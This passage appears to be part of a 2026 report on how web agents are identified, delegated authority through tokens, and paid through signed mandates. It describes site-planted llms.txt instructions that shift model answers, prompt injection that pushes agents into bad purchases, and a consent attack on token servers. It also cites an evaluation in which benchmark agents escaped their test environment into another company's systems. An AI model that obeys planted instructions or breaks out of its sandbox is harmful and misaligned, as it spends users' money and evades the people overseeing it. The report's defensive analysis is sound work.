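A site's robots.txt was a poor guide to whether the site would refuse programs that fetch pages for users. Of these refusals, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the program, while 62% of the sites that disallowed such a program served it anyway. An agent therefore can't plan around refusals by reading the file first. Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) describes a Cloudflare tool that could narrow this gap by rewriting a site's robots.txt to match its control panel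 settings.

A refusal can also mislead the user. Chen and colleagues gave six open-weight models the text of 38 refused pages and asked ordinary questions about the sites. The share of pages with materially different answers was 83–100 percentage points higher for refusals than for natural page changes. A user who asks about a hotel may get an answer based on an error message unless the agent reports that the hotel's site refused it access.

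Most altered pages were shorter or simpler versions that sites also gave to the invented bot. Chen and colleagues checked by hand and found only four sites with text for AI systems that was missing from the browser's copy. One was a major news publisher that added a bank's sponsored text for visitors using an AI system's name, but not for browsers or Googlebot.

Sites more often address agents openly, through llms.txt, a file of information for language models. The file was present on 17% of the domains that served a page, and in about 70 cases it contained instructions on how to describe the site or which of its pages or products to favour. In tests on 59 sites, adding such an instruction raised the share of answers that matched it from 50.0% to 56.9%. Warning the models that the text was untrusted barely changed the effect. A hotel could use the same file to state a genuine booking rule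 or to advertise itself, and the agent's model would have to distinguish between them.

### Why an honest name can cost access

When sites refused Chen and colleagues' program under an AI name, switching to Chrome's name removed 61% of the refusals on a university network and 69% on a home connection. An operator that wants its agents to see more pages therefore has a reason to disguise them. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers.

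Large operators can avoid the penalty because they can prove that a request comes from their own agent. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's own fetcher for 180 pages that sites had refused to the researchers' program, which called itself Claude-User. The fetcher retrieved 77% of them and declined another 14% because of robots.txt or another opt-out. Sites blocked only 2%. Most of these sites therefore had no objection to Claude and had refused the researchers' program because it used Claude's name from an unlisted address, much as sites have long refused programs that falsely claim to be Googlebot. An operator that rents its addresses can't prove its identity this way.

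The copies in this experiment were impostors, however, which sites have good reason to refuse. A small operator that gave its own, little-known name would be in the same position as the invented research bot, which 5.7% of sites refused. That is still about eleven times the rate for Firefox, and on travel sites it was 18%. Agents that honestly identify themselves by the default name of a common tool are refused more often. HeadlessChrome, the name Chrome gives when it runs without a window, was refused by 18.6% of sites.

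Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests as the remedy, but they did not test any. Their data show that sites admit one verified fetcher, Anthropic's, but don't show that sites would admit an unknown company's fetcher because it signed its requests. They tested no other company's fetcher, so we don't know from their study how sites treat the genuine ChatGPT-User.

Refusal rates depend on where the visitor connects from. For AI names they were 13–23% on the home connection and 7–16% from an Australian data centre, though the names ranked in nearly the same order. The measurements cover a short period in October 2026 and leave out sites that refused even the Chrome visits.

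Parallax only read public pages, which is the larger gap for someone booking a trip. It did not log in, search for dates or go to a checkout, and its text comparison can miss a change as small as one number. It would probably have missed an airline that quoted agents a higher fare than it quoted people.

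## Passing a user's authority to an agent and onwards

Even if the airline recognises the trip agent by its signature and admits such agents, it must still check whether this customer has let the agent use this account and buy a ticket. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service can establish that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

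In delegation, a user grants an agent limited authority, and the agent may pass part of it on. The limits depend on what the user hands over.

### A password, a session or a limited token

An agent with the user's password for an airline's website can do everything the user can do there. It can book a flight, but it can also spend the user's air miles, read a stored passport number or change the contact address. An agent given a logged-in session instead never sees the password, but it can do nearly as much. The airline may ask for the password again before a sensitive change, but otherwise it accepts whatever the agent does.

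In both cases the airline's records show only that the customer logged in. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for heads of public services and businesses, advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action. To withdraw an agent's access, the user has to change the password or end the session, which may also lock out other programs that use the same login.

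A limited token is a piece of data that a service accepts in place of a password, but only for certain operations and for a certain time. Services usually issue these tokens through OAuth, the standard behind the screens where an app requests access to someone's calendar. The agent never holds the user's password, as WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) explains.

Most shopping by agents still goes through stores' ordinary pages, where the agent acts as a guest or inside the customer's session. A user can grant an agent narrower authority than the full session only if the store has built an interface that accepts tokens.

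### OAuth on the airline account

OAuth separates the service that does the work from the authorization server, which signs customers in and issues tokens. The airline would probably run both. The steps below follow the sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which applies OAuth to agents:

1. The agent sends the booking service a request without a token. The service refuses it, and its reply shows where to find the authorization server and which scopes the agent needs. A scope is a short label for one kind of access, such as `bookings:create`.
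2. The agent's software makes up a secret and opens the airline's login page in the user's browser. The address it opens includes the scopes it wants and a scrambled form of the secret.
3. The user signs in on the airline's own page, sees which software is asking for what, and approves or refuses.
4. The airline sends the browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code.
5. The software exchanges the code for a token and reveals the secret. A thief who copied the code would not have the secret, so the exchange would fail.
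6. The agent attaches the token to every request it makes to the booking service.

The contents of the token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "scope": "fares:read bookings:create",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `sub` is the customer, and `client_id` is the software the customer approved. `aud` is the audience, the service that may accept the token, and `exp` is the time it expires, after an hour. The booking service checks the issuer's signature, then the audience, the expiry time and the scope. It would accept a request to book a seat and refuse one to spend air miles.

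A valid token proves that someone who was logged in as the customer approved these kinds of access for this software. It contains nothing about Singapore, the dates or the $900, so the agent could use it to book a business-class seat to Sydney. The token also works for anyone who obtains it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service. A token can be tied to a key that the agent must prove it holds, but the one in the example above is not.

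### Withdrawing permission

An agent that needs access for more than an hour can use a refresh token, a separate credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. The user withdraws permission by removing the agent in the airline's account settings, and the airline then cancels the refresh token.

The current access token may keep working after the user withdraws permission. If the booking service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will accept the token for up to an hour after withdrawal. If it checks every request with the authorization server, withdrawal takes effect at once, but each request takes longer and bookings stop whenever that server is down. The Model Context Protocol recommends short-lived tokens to protect against leaks, but doesn't specify a lifetime. Short lifetimes also limit the delay before withdrawal takes effect.

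AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, describes another arrangement in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). An administrator lists the tools an agent may use, and the software checks the list each time the agent calls one. A change to the list can therefore apply to the next call, even if the agent's token has not expired.

None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done, such as buying the ticket a minute before the user withdrew permission.

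### The rules for tools and for other agents

The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, dates from 28 July 2026. Authorisation is optional, so a server may accept requests from anyone. If a server requires it, the agent's software must name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server.

Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent's software should request only the scopes it needs. If the server refuses a request without listing the required scopes, the software asks for every scope in the server's published list, so the size of the grant depends on how carefully the server's owner wrote that list. An agent that later needs more access gets an error naming the missing scopes, then requests a new token covering both the old and new scopes. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains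 that this suits long tasks, which may need additional privileges as new information comes in. But it also makes permissions accumulate. An agent that reads fares in the morning, books at noon and changes a seat in the evening ends the day with all three permissions, although it now needs only one.

Tabata counts six changes to authorisation in the July version, all of which clarify existing OAuth practice. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the security vendor Tigera, objects that they only strengthen how a client proves its identity to a server. Whoever runs the server still has to handle delegation, decisions about individual requests and audit.

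Agent2Agent (A2A), the protocol for handing a task to another agent, reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May. Each agent can publish an Agent Card that describes its skills, the scopes each skill requires, and the login methods the agent accepts. The receiving agent must check authorization for every operation on a task, including viewing it, but sets its own authorization rules.

Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause during a task to ask for authorisation. For example, the hotel's agent might be allowed to hold a room but need consent for a non-refundable deposit. It pauses its task, and the travel agent pauses its own and passes the request to the user. A2A does not define what the user's "yes" covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. According to AGNTCY, the working draft adds that an agent must not assume the answer covers later messages in the same task, unless the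 agent's developer, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension has defined it that way. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* would let the hotel's agent ask for a specific digital credential when it pauses.

The two protocols also differ in what a filter can check. An MCP call includes a tool name, such as `book_room`, that a rule can allow or forbid. An A2A message is free text, such as "take the room if breakfast is included", with no field for the operation. AGNTCY suggests adding a field that can only narrow what the sender may do, because otherwise a dishonest sender could gain authority just by declaring it. If the field contains "hold a room" but the sender asks for a purchase in the text, the hotel's agent should refuse or pause. Nobody has registered an extension that adds this field.

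| | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Is authorisation required? | No, it is optional | Yes, but each agent sets its own rules |
| How does the caller learn what it needs? | From the server's refusal or published list | From the Agent Card |
| Does the request name the operation? | Yes, by tool name | No |
| What happens when permission runs out? | An error, then a request for a wider token | The task pauses until someone decides |
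| Can an agent pass authority on? | A server must not forward the token it received | Undefined, though requests for permission can pass up a chain |
| How does permission end? | Tokens expire, preferably soon | Undefined |

### Involving the hotel's agent

The hotel on the Singapore trip offers to collect the guest from the airport, so its booking agent needs to know when the flight lands. The travel agent could send the time without delegating any authority, but flight times can change, so the hotel's agent asks for access to the booking.

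Forwarding the travel agent's own token would be the easiest solution but a bad one, because the token includes `bookings:create`, which would let the hotel's agent buy flights in the customer's name. The airline would attribute those purchases to the travel agent, whose identifier is in the token. To stop the hotel's agent, the airline would have to cancel the token for both agents. BIAN's *Integration Guide*, written for banks, warns of the same failures: without a token that records the authority the agent was given, an agent further down the chain can claim broader authority than intended, and nobody can quickly stop all such agents if the one above them is compromised.

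MCP forbids a server to forward a token it received. To call another service, the server must get a separate token from that service's authorization server. Non-Human & AI Identity Journal's *What breaks when an MCP server passes client tokens to upstream APIs?* describes the danger as a "confused deputy", a program that others can trick into using its authority on their behalf. The audience check catches many of these cases, because a bank would reject a token issued for the airline. It wouldn't help here, because the hotel's agent would present the airline's token to the airline. To prevent that, the token would have to be tied to the travel agent's key, so that the hotel's agent couldn't use it.

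Separate tokens can also reach the wrong party. Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes an attack on servers that connect agents to an outside service. The user has already approved the server once, and a cookie in their browser records the approval. An attacker registers its own software with the server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service detects the cookie and skips the approval screen. The attacker then receives an authorization code and exchanges it for a token. The server can prevent this by asking for the user's consent for each new piece of software.

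The better course on the trip is for the travel agent to ask the airline for a narrower token made out to the hotel's agent. AGNTCY published an illustration of such a token, which its own software does not issue yet. Adapted to the airport pickup, it would contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "sub": "customer-48213",
  "aud": "https://api.airline.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://hotel-agent.example",
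    "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example" }
  },
  "exp": 1796465700,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "flight_booking",
    "actions": ["read_arrival_time"],
    "identifier": "7Q2KSN"
  }]
}
```

The customer is the same, but `act` now lists the hotel's agent as the one acting, with the travel agent nested inside as the one it got its authority from. The last part permits one action on one booking. If P₀ is the set of actions the user approved, P₁ what the travel agent holds and P₂ what the hotel's agent holds, and t₀, t₁ and t₂ are the times at which each grant ends, then authority shrinks properly when

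P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀ and t₂ ≤ t₁ ≤ t₀.

The rule about time is awkward for travel because the travel agent's token lasts an hour, whereas the flight may be weeks away. The hotel's agent would have to keep requesting new tokens. The airline can check at each renewal that the user still agrees, but the travel agent must stay available long after it has finished the booking.

The rule about actions also does not control totals. Suppose the travel agent may spend $900 and gives one helper a token for up to $900 on flights and another a token for up to $900 on hotels. Each token is within the parent's limit, but together the helpers can spend $1,800. Preventing this requires checking every payment against a shared running total.

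### A record of who authorised whom

A narrower token is useful to the airline only if the airline can verify how the hotel's agent got it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding credentials for agents to OAuth and to OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in. One token would identify the user, another would describe the agent, and a delegation token would link the two and set out what the agent may do. A service could check the signatures and see who the agent was acting for.

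Several 2026 proposals extend this idea to longer chains. They are individual drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which it has not endorsed. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* applies the shrinking rule to every delegation, counts the delegations so far, and adds each token's identifier to a chain that reveals tampering. Its tokens also carry a hash of the user's original instruction, a fingerprint computed from the text. The airline can't read the $900 limit from the hash, but if the user and the agent operator later produce different versions of the instruction, at most one should match it. A match shows that the text has not changed since the token was issued, but not that the user wrote it.

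IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would tie tokens to a particular task and a declared purpose, because ordinary scopes are not expressive enough for agents. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) covers how agents delegate to each other and how a withdrawal of authority passes from one agent to the next. The two proposals are unrelated but both use the abbreviation AAP, which suggests how unsettled the field is.

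The IETF's established groups are working on smaller pieces of the problem. One OAuth draft lets software use a Web address as its identifier, so an airline can look up an agent it has never dealt with, and MCP already recommends this method. Another group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), works on identities for running programs. At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed a difficulty that Flanagan describes. An OAuth identifier may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it, and standards have not always made clear which. If the travel agent starts a helper to compare hotels, the airline might need to identify the product, the copy or the helper, depending on what it wants to prevent.

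The same meeting held a "Birds of a Feather" session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). The IETF uses these sessions to explore a subject before it sets up a working group, so a standard for tracing delegation across agents is still some way off.

### One account behind a shared agent

An operator such as Meta sends requests for many customers from the same cloud. If one customer uses the agent to reserve seats and abandon them, an airline's simplest response is to block the operator, which also blocks its other customers. Cloudflare's example of people caught by such a block is honest users who only want to order a pizza. A delegation token would let the airline tell customers apart, but few agents carry one.

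Cloudflare's Hashed User ID works without any help from the operator. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that when someone logs in to a site on Cloudflare's network, Cloudflare turns what they entered in the username field into a scrambled code. The code is always the same for a given username on a given site but differs between sites, and Cloudflare does not store the username. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the site's owner has to turn the feature on, and can then see what each account is doing and block individual accounts. So far it is in early access for large customers that buy Cloudflare's bot management.

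The airline already knew which customer each account belonged to. The code lets Cloudflare act on an account's requests before they reach the airline. It does not cover fare pages that an agent reads without logging in, and a determined abuser can open another account. It also does not show whether a person or an agent is using the account, or whether the customer agreed to the purchase.

Cloudflare presented this as an interim measure in its November post on agents. According to Rijo, the post's main principle is that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent acts between them. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to bring proposals to standards bodies, but has not named its members. Cloudflare's argument covers agents on remote servers, and it treats agents in the user's own browser separately.

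### Accountability and privacy

Every link in a delegation chain that helps to assign responsibility also reveals something about the user. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a set amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that receives this full instruction learns much more than one that receives only a search for flights. If several services can recognise the same user, they can piece together facts that none of them needed.

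sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's view of the problem as a trilemma: a system that limits how much each visitor does can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. Named agents that sign their own requests give up anonymity. Anonymous passes can preserve accountability if some central body issues them and limits how many each person gets, which makes that body powerful. Without either, a site has no way to tell a new visitor from one it blocked yesterday.

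One compromise is to give each user behind a shared agent a pseudonym, as requested in 2025 IETF slides on anti-abuse systems. The request explicitly did not include the user's real identity. The Hashed User ID is such a pseudonym. It differs from site to site, so the airline and the hotel cannot match their customers by comparing IDs. They could still match them by name or email address, and both have to trust Cloudflare, which handles the logins.

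An agent needs to identify its user at some steps but not others. When it books a trip, the airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, but the 40 hotels whose pages the agent reads and rejects do not. A sensible design would reveal nothing about the user while the agent compares prices, and would give the necessary details only to the companies it books with. A single delegation token that the agent showed everywhere would reveal the user's details to every site.

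### "May book" and what the user meant

Suppose the user asked for a refundable room near the conference venue, and the hotel receives a token that permits a booking. Loosemore considers the new problem to be turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check without asking for more information about the person than it needs.

Some of a user's wishes are easy to turn into formal rules. "Refundable" can become a field set to true, if the hotel's system has one. "Near the venue" needs somebody to choose a distance, such as one kilometre, and "quiet" has no matching field. South and colleagues suggest translating permissions in ordinary language into formal access rules that people can inspect. A language model would probably do the translating, and it could make mistakes, as one did when it mislabelled tools in Yan's simulation. AGNTCY keeps the user's stated goal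 out of the rules and would show it to the person who approves an action, because no service can test a request against free prose.

Permissions also restrict only what passes through the service's checks. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation to argue for task-specific tokens. In that evaluation, agents told to solve a benchmark exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Narrower tokens could reduce what such an agent can do with the access it was given, but they would not have closed the flaw.

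More precise limits also have drawbacks for the user. If the token sent to the hotel includes a maximum price of $430, the hotel learns how much the user is willing to pay and has little reason to offer the room for less. The hotel would also be checking a limit meant to protect the user from the hotel itself. A card issuer could apply the limit instead, perhaps using a payment mandate, which is a signed record of what the user has authorised the agent to buy. The hotel would then learn only whether the payment went through.

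## Payments and contracts made by agents

People who pay by card online normally see the total before they approve it. If an agent pays, the bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Several new schemes try to address this problem. Some handle the order, some the proof of permission and some the transfer of money, so a single purchase can use more than one.

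### Buying the flight under a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to prove that an agent has permission to make a purchase. It uses two mandates so that each company sees only the information it needs. The checkout mandate describes the purchase and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate describes the payment and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider (the company that supplies the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet provider).

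A user who is present can sign both mandates after seeing the exact ticket. A user who wants the agent to finish alone signs a set of limits in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the second case, which for the flight to Singapore would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One lists the merchants and items it may choose from, and the other the payees and the most it may spend.
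2. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary code with no language model, shows both drafts to the user. The user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
3. The agent chooses a flight. The airline signs a description of the order, including the $520 price.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this order alone. Both contain a hash of the airline's description, which ties the payment to the purchase.
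5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, checks the amount and payee against the user's limits, and issues a payment token for this purchase. The card network may run the same checks.
6. The airline receives the token and both checkout mandates. It checks that the hash matches its current order and that the order meets the user's conditions, then starts the payment.
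7. The airline's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge.
8. The airline signs a receipt for the order, and the processor signs one for the payment.

A shortened open payment mandate for the flight might contain:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
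      "currency": "USD", "max": 60000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "airline_1",
                    "name": "Example Airline",
                    "website": "https://airline.example" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "FzLo..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "x": "QpSy..." } },
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

- `vct` gives the type and version of the mandate.
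- `max` is the highest price in cents, here $600. The documentation defines this field as a whole number of cents, yet one of its own examples gives 100.50. Two programs that interpreted the field differently would disagree by a factor of 100.
- `allowed_payees` limits who may receive the money.
- `reference` ties this mandate to the matching open checkout mandate.
- `cnf` contains the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key.

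AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker and require every check to run in ordinary code. If a prompt injection in a hotel review led the agent to spend $700 on the flight, the agent could still sign the order, but the credential provider would refuse to issue a token.

However, this protection does not cover every part of a user's instruction. AP2's standard rule for items uses a list of product identifiers, which works for a particular pair of shoes but not for "a refundable flight on Friday". Developers can define additional rules, but the airline's software would have to support them. A merchant that is unsure whether an order fits the instruction can also require the agent to get the user's approval.

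Reuse of an open mandate is another weak point. The agent must not sign a second order under the same mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. But AP2 allows, and does not require, credential providers and networks to reject overlapping orders. If they did not track earlier orders, a hijacked agent with a $600 limit might buy two $520 flights. AP2's budget rule for repeated payments also depends on someone keeping a running total.

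### What the records can prove

After the purchase, the agent and the airline can each supply the checkout mandate and its receipt. The agent, the credential provider, the network and the payment processor can supply the payment mandate and its receipt. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how to match the two pairs by recomputing their hashes. If everything matches, the records are evidence of what each party saw.

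The bank that hears the user's complaint may have only the payment mandate, which shows a $520 payment to the airline but not which flight the agent ordered. The bank would then have to get the checkout mandate from the airline or the agent. AP2 has no automated way to request it and no rule on how long anyone must keep it.

AP2 also allows an agent operator on a list of trusted companies to provide the trusted surface and sign for the user with its own key. The signature then proves only that the operator's software recorded an approval. If the user denies having approved the purchase, the main evidence against them comes from the operator, which might otherwise have to pay.

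In the hotel booking example, the signed order could settle a dispute about terms. But suppose the hotel's agent offers breakfast in its messages, then signs an order that doesn't include it. The mandates cover only the signed order, so to rely on the earlier promise, the user would need a copy of the conversation and a contract law that takes it into account.

AP2 is still at an early stage. In April 2026, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. In July, Lumar's *AP2*, a guide for website owners, described adoption as "early pilots".

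### Card tokens, checkout protocols and small payments

Card networks are adapting for agents the tokens that phone wallets use in place of card numbers. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes a June 2026 scheme in which Visa ties each token to one agent. The user can set spending caps, limit the agent to certain merchants and require it to ask for approval above a chosen amount. Mastercard has a similar product called Agent Pay.

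OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened on 13 November, is stricter. The user adds a card once, but must review the items, the total and the card before every purchase and approve them with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, expiry date and security code, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Merchants can therefore take the payment through their existing systems, and neither they nor the agent sees the real card details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use the wallet at launch, so the user in Germany could not yet pay for the trip this way.

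Agents may not always need approval for each purchase. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that OpenAI eventually wants its agents to have more control. Once they have it, OpenAI will need something like AP2's limits, which are set in advance.

Checkout protocols cover the order itself. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI developed with Stripe, the user clicks "Buy" in ChatGPT and the order goes to the merchant's system. The merchant can accept or decline it and takes payment through its usual provider, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. VentureBeat reports that the merchant remains the seller and handles delivery and returns. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Instant Checkout, the first big product built on ACP, struggled. OpenAI shelved it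 in early 2026. Google backs another format, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which handles catalogues and checkouts and can carry AP2 mandates.

None of this suits a payment of a few cents for one page or one database query. Such payments can use x402, which Coinbase built around code 402, the same reply that intermediaries use to charge for pages. The server replies with a price and the forms of payment it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server, or a company acting for it, verifies and collects the payment, and then the server sends the resource.

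x402 can carry card payments as well as stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*). Mastercard has built a tool on x402 that lets a small business give an agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign. The form of payment matters if something goes wrong, because card payments come with dispute rules and stablecoin transfers usually don't.

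| Scheme | What the user approves | Who can refuse the payment | Who bears a wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Limits in advance, or the exact order | Credential provider, network, merchant, payment processor, card issuer | AP2 supplies evidence; the rules for the card or account decide |
| Visa's agent tokens | Caps, permitted merchants and a threshold for asking | The user above the threshold, the network, the card issuer, the merchant | Decided by the usual card rules |
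| ChatGPT Wallet | Every purchase | The user, the network, the card issuer, the merchant | Decided by the usual card rules; the merchant handles returns |
| ACP | Each order, by clicking "Buy" | The user, the merchant, its payment provider, the card issuer | Decided by the usual card rules; the merchant handles returns |
| x402 with a stablecoin | Whatever limits the wallet offers | The wallet before it signs, or the seller | Usually the user, unless the seller gives a refund |

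### When the $520 flight goes wrong

No scheme in the table creates a new right to a refund for an agent's bad judgement. The user has to rely on rules written for people's own payments, which differ by country and by type of card:

- On a US credit card, the customer owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. The customer can also dispute a charge for something the merchant did not deliver as agreed, by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement.
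- On a US debit card, the customer owes up to $50 for unauthorised use if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and up to $500 if they report it later. Losses can be unlimited if the customer ignores a statement for more than 60 days. Federal law gives no matching right to dispute a failed delivery, although the card networks' own rules often do.
- In the European Union, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer bears at most €50, unless they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

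The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the payment counts as authorised.

Suppose first that the user wanted a refundable seat this Friday, and the agent, acting within its mandate, buys a non-refundable one for the Friday after. The payee and price are within the limits, so every check succeeds. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives a similar example. A family's agent stays within a $5,000 budget and every merchant delivers what it ordered, but the agent books flights for the wrong weekend and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags.

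The user has little chance of getting this money back from a bank. In the United States, they could argue that the agent had no authority to buy that date. Credit card law makes this difficult because it counts apparent authority, meaning authority that the cardholder's conduct led others to believe in. Debit card law requires actual authority, but generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and had not yet told the bank to stop that person's payments. Both laws concern use by another "person", and it is not settled how they apply to software. In *Can You Get Your Money Back*, Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky".

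In the EU, the user's consent to the mandate probably makes the payment authorised. A customer can reclaim a card payment within eight weeks if they approved it without an exact amount and the merchant charged more than they could reasonably have expected. But $520 is hardly unexpected under a $600 limit. The EU's 14-day right to cancel an online purchase excludes flights and hotel rooms booked for fixed dates. The user's remaining options are the fare conditions and a possible claim against the agent operator.

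The result is different if a page deceives the agent. A fake airline site might take the $520 and issue no ticket. With a US credit card, the user can dispute the charge because nobody provided the flight. With a US debit card or a European card, the user would mostly depend on the card network's chargeback procedure, in which the user's bank takes a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank. If a page only persuades the agent to buy a worse ticket from the real airline, the result is the same as in the first situation.

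Prompt injection makes "authorised" harder to define. If a web page tricks an agent into revealing payment details and a criminal uses them, the payment is unauthorised under US debit card rules, which cover access obtained by fraud. If the page tricks the agent into sending the money itself, a bank can argue that the customer's own agent made the payment, even though the customer did nothing different. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 that payment providers should refund customers deceived by criminals posing as the provider, but that rule would not cover a criminal posing as an airline.

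A mandate that allowed only the real airline would have blocked the false site in step 5. But the agent drafts the mandate, so if it had already been deceived, it could list the false site as allowed. The user would then have to spot the wrong address before confirming.

The user's claim is strongest when someone uses a stolen mandate. AP2 makes a stolen mandate hard to use, because the thief also needs the agent's private key and a closed mandate fits only one order. A thief who got both the mandate and the key, perhaps by breaking into the operator's computers, could buy a ticket that passed every check. The payment would still be unauthorised, so the limits of $50 and €50 would normally apply. Under EU law, a record that a payment method was used correctly does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, so a valid mandate alone might not be enough for a bank to win.

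EU law also makes advance mandates harder to use. For most online payments that a customer starts, the bank must check two independent proofs of identity, and the approval must be specific to the amount and the payee. An open mandate sets a maximum price but not the final one. A European bank may therefore require the user to approve the $520, and AP2 allows any party to the payment to request this approval.

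### Whether the purchase binds the user

Refund rules decide whether a bank returns the money. Contract law decides whether the user owed it to the airline in the first place.

In the United States, the main law on such contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the resulting terms. The user's agent can therefore buy a flight from the airline's booking software, or a room from the hotel's, without anyone watching. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only if the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind.

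Under UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can cancel the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule protects a person who types 11 tickets instead of 1 into an airline's form. It does not cover the booking for the wrong Friday, because the user typed nothing into the airline's form and their own agent made the error.

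The ordinary law of mistake applies instead. When only one party is mistaken, a US court will usually release that party only if the other caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. For example, an airline that sells a seat for next Friday at the normal fare has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is newer and covers systems that use AI. It comes from the United Nations body for international trade law and takes effect only where a country enacts it. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. In the trip example, that person is most naturally the traveller, because the operator runs the software but is not trying to buy a flight.

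The Model Law also has a rule for unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the airline cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the agent ordered 40 seats on one flight for a single named passenger, the airline would probably have to let the user out of the contract. The rule again does not help the user whose agent booked the wrong Friday, because the airline sees an ordinary booking.

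Better mandates could change that result. Wagman wants them to record the user's priorities and when the agent must ask first, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". If the checkout mandate contained that condition in a form the airline's software had to check, the airline could hardly claim that it had no reason to know of it.

### Programs whose actions nobody can predict

These rules arguably fit older software better. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a trading program that had sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they rested on a mistake the seller must have known about. No person at the selling company had known of the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer knew and believed when writing the software,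 and it upheld the contracts. This approach made sense because the program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input.

It is much harder to apply to a language model. Nobody at the operator considered flights to Singapore in December when training the model, and the user knows only what they asked for. If the law requires a human state of mind behind the agent's choice of ticket, there may not be one. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that agents strain legal systems that rely on identifiable actors, bounded actions and a review afterwards.

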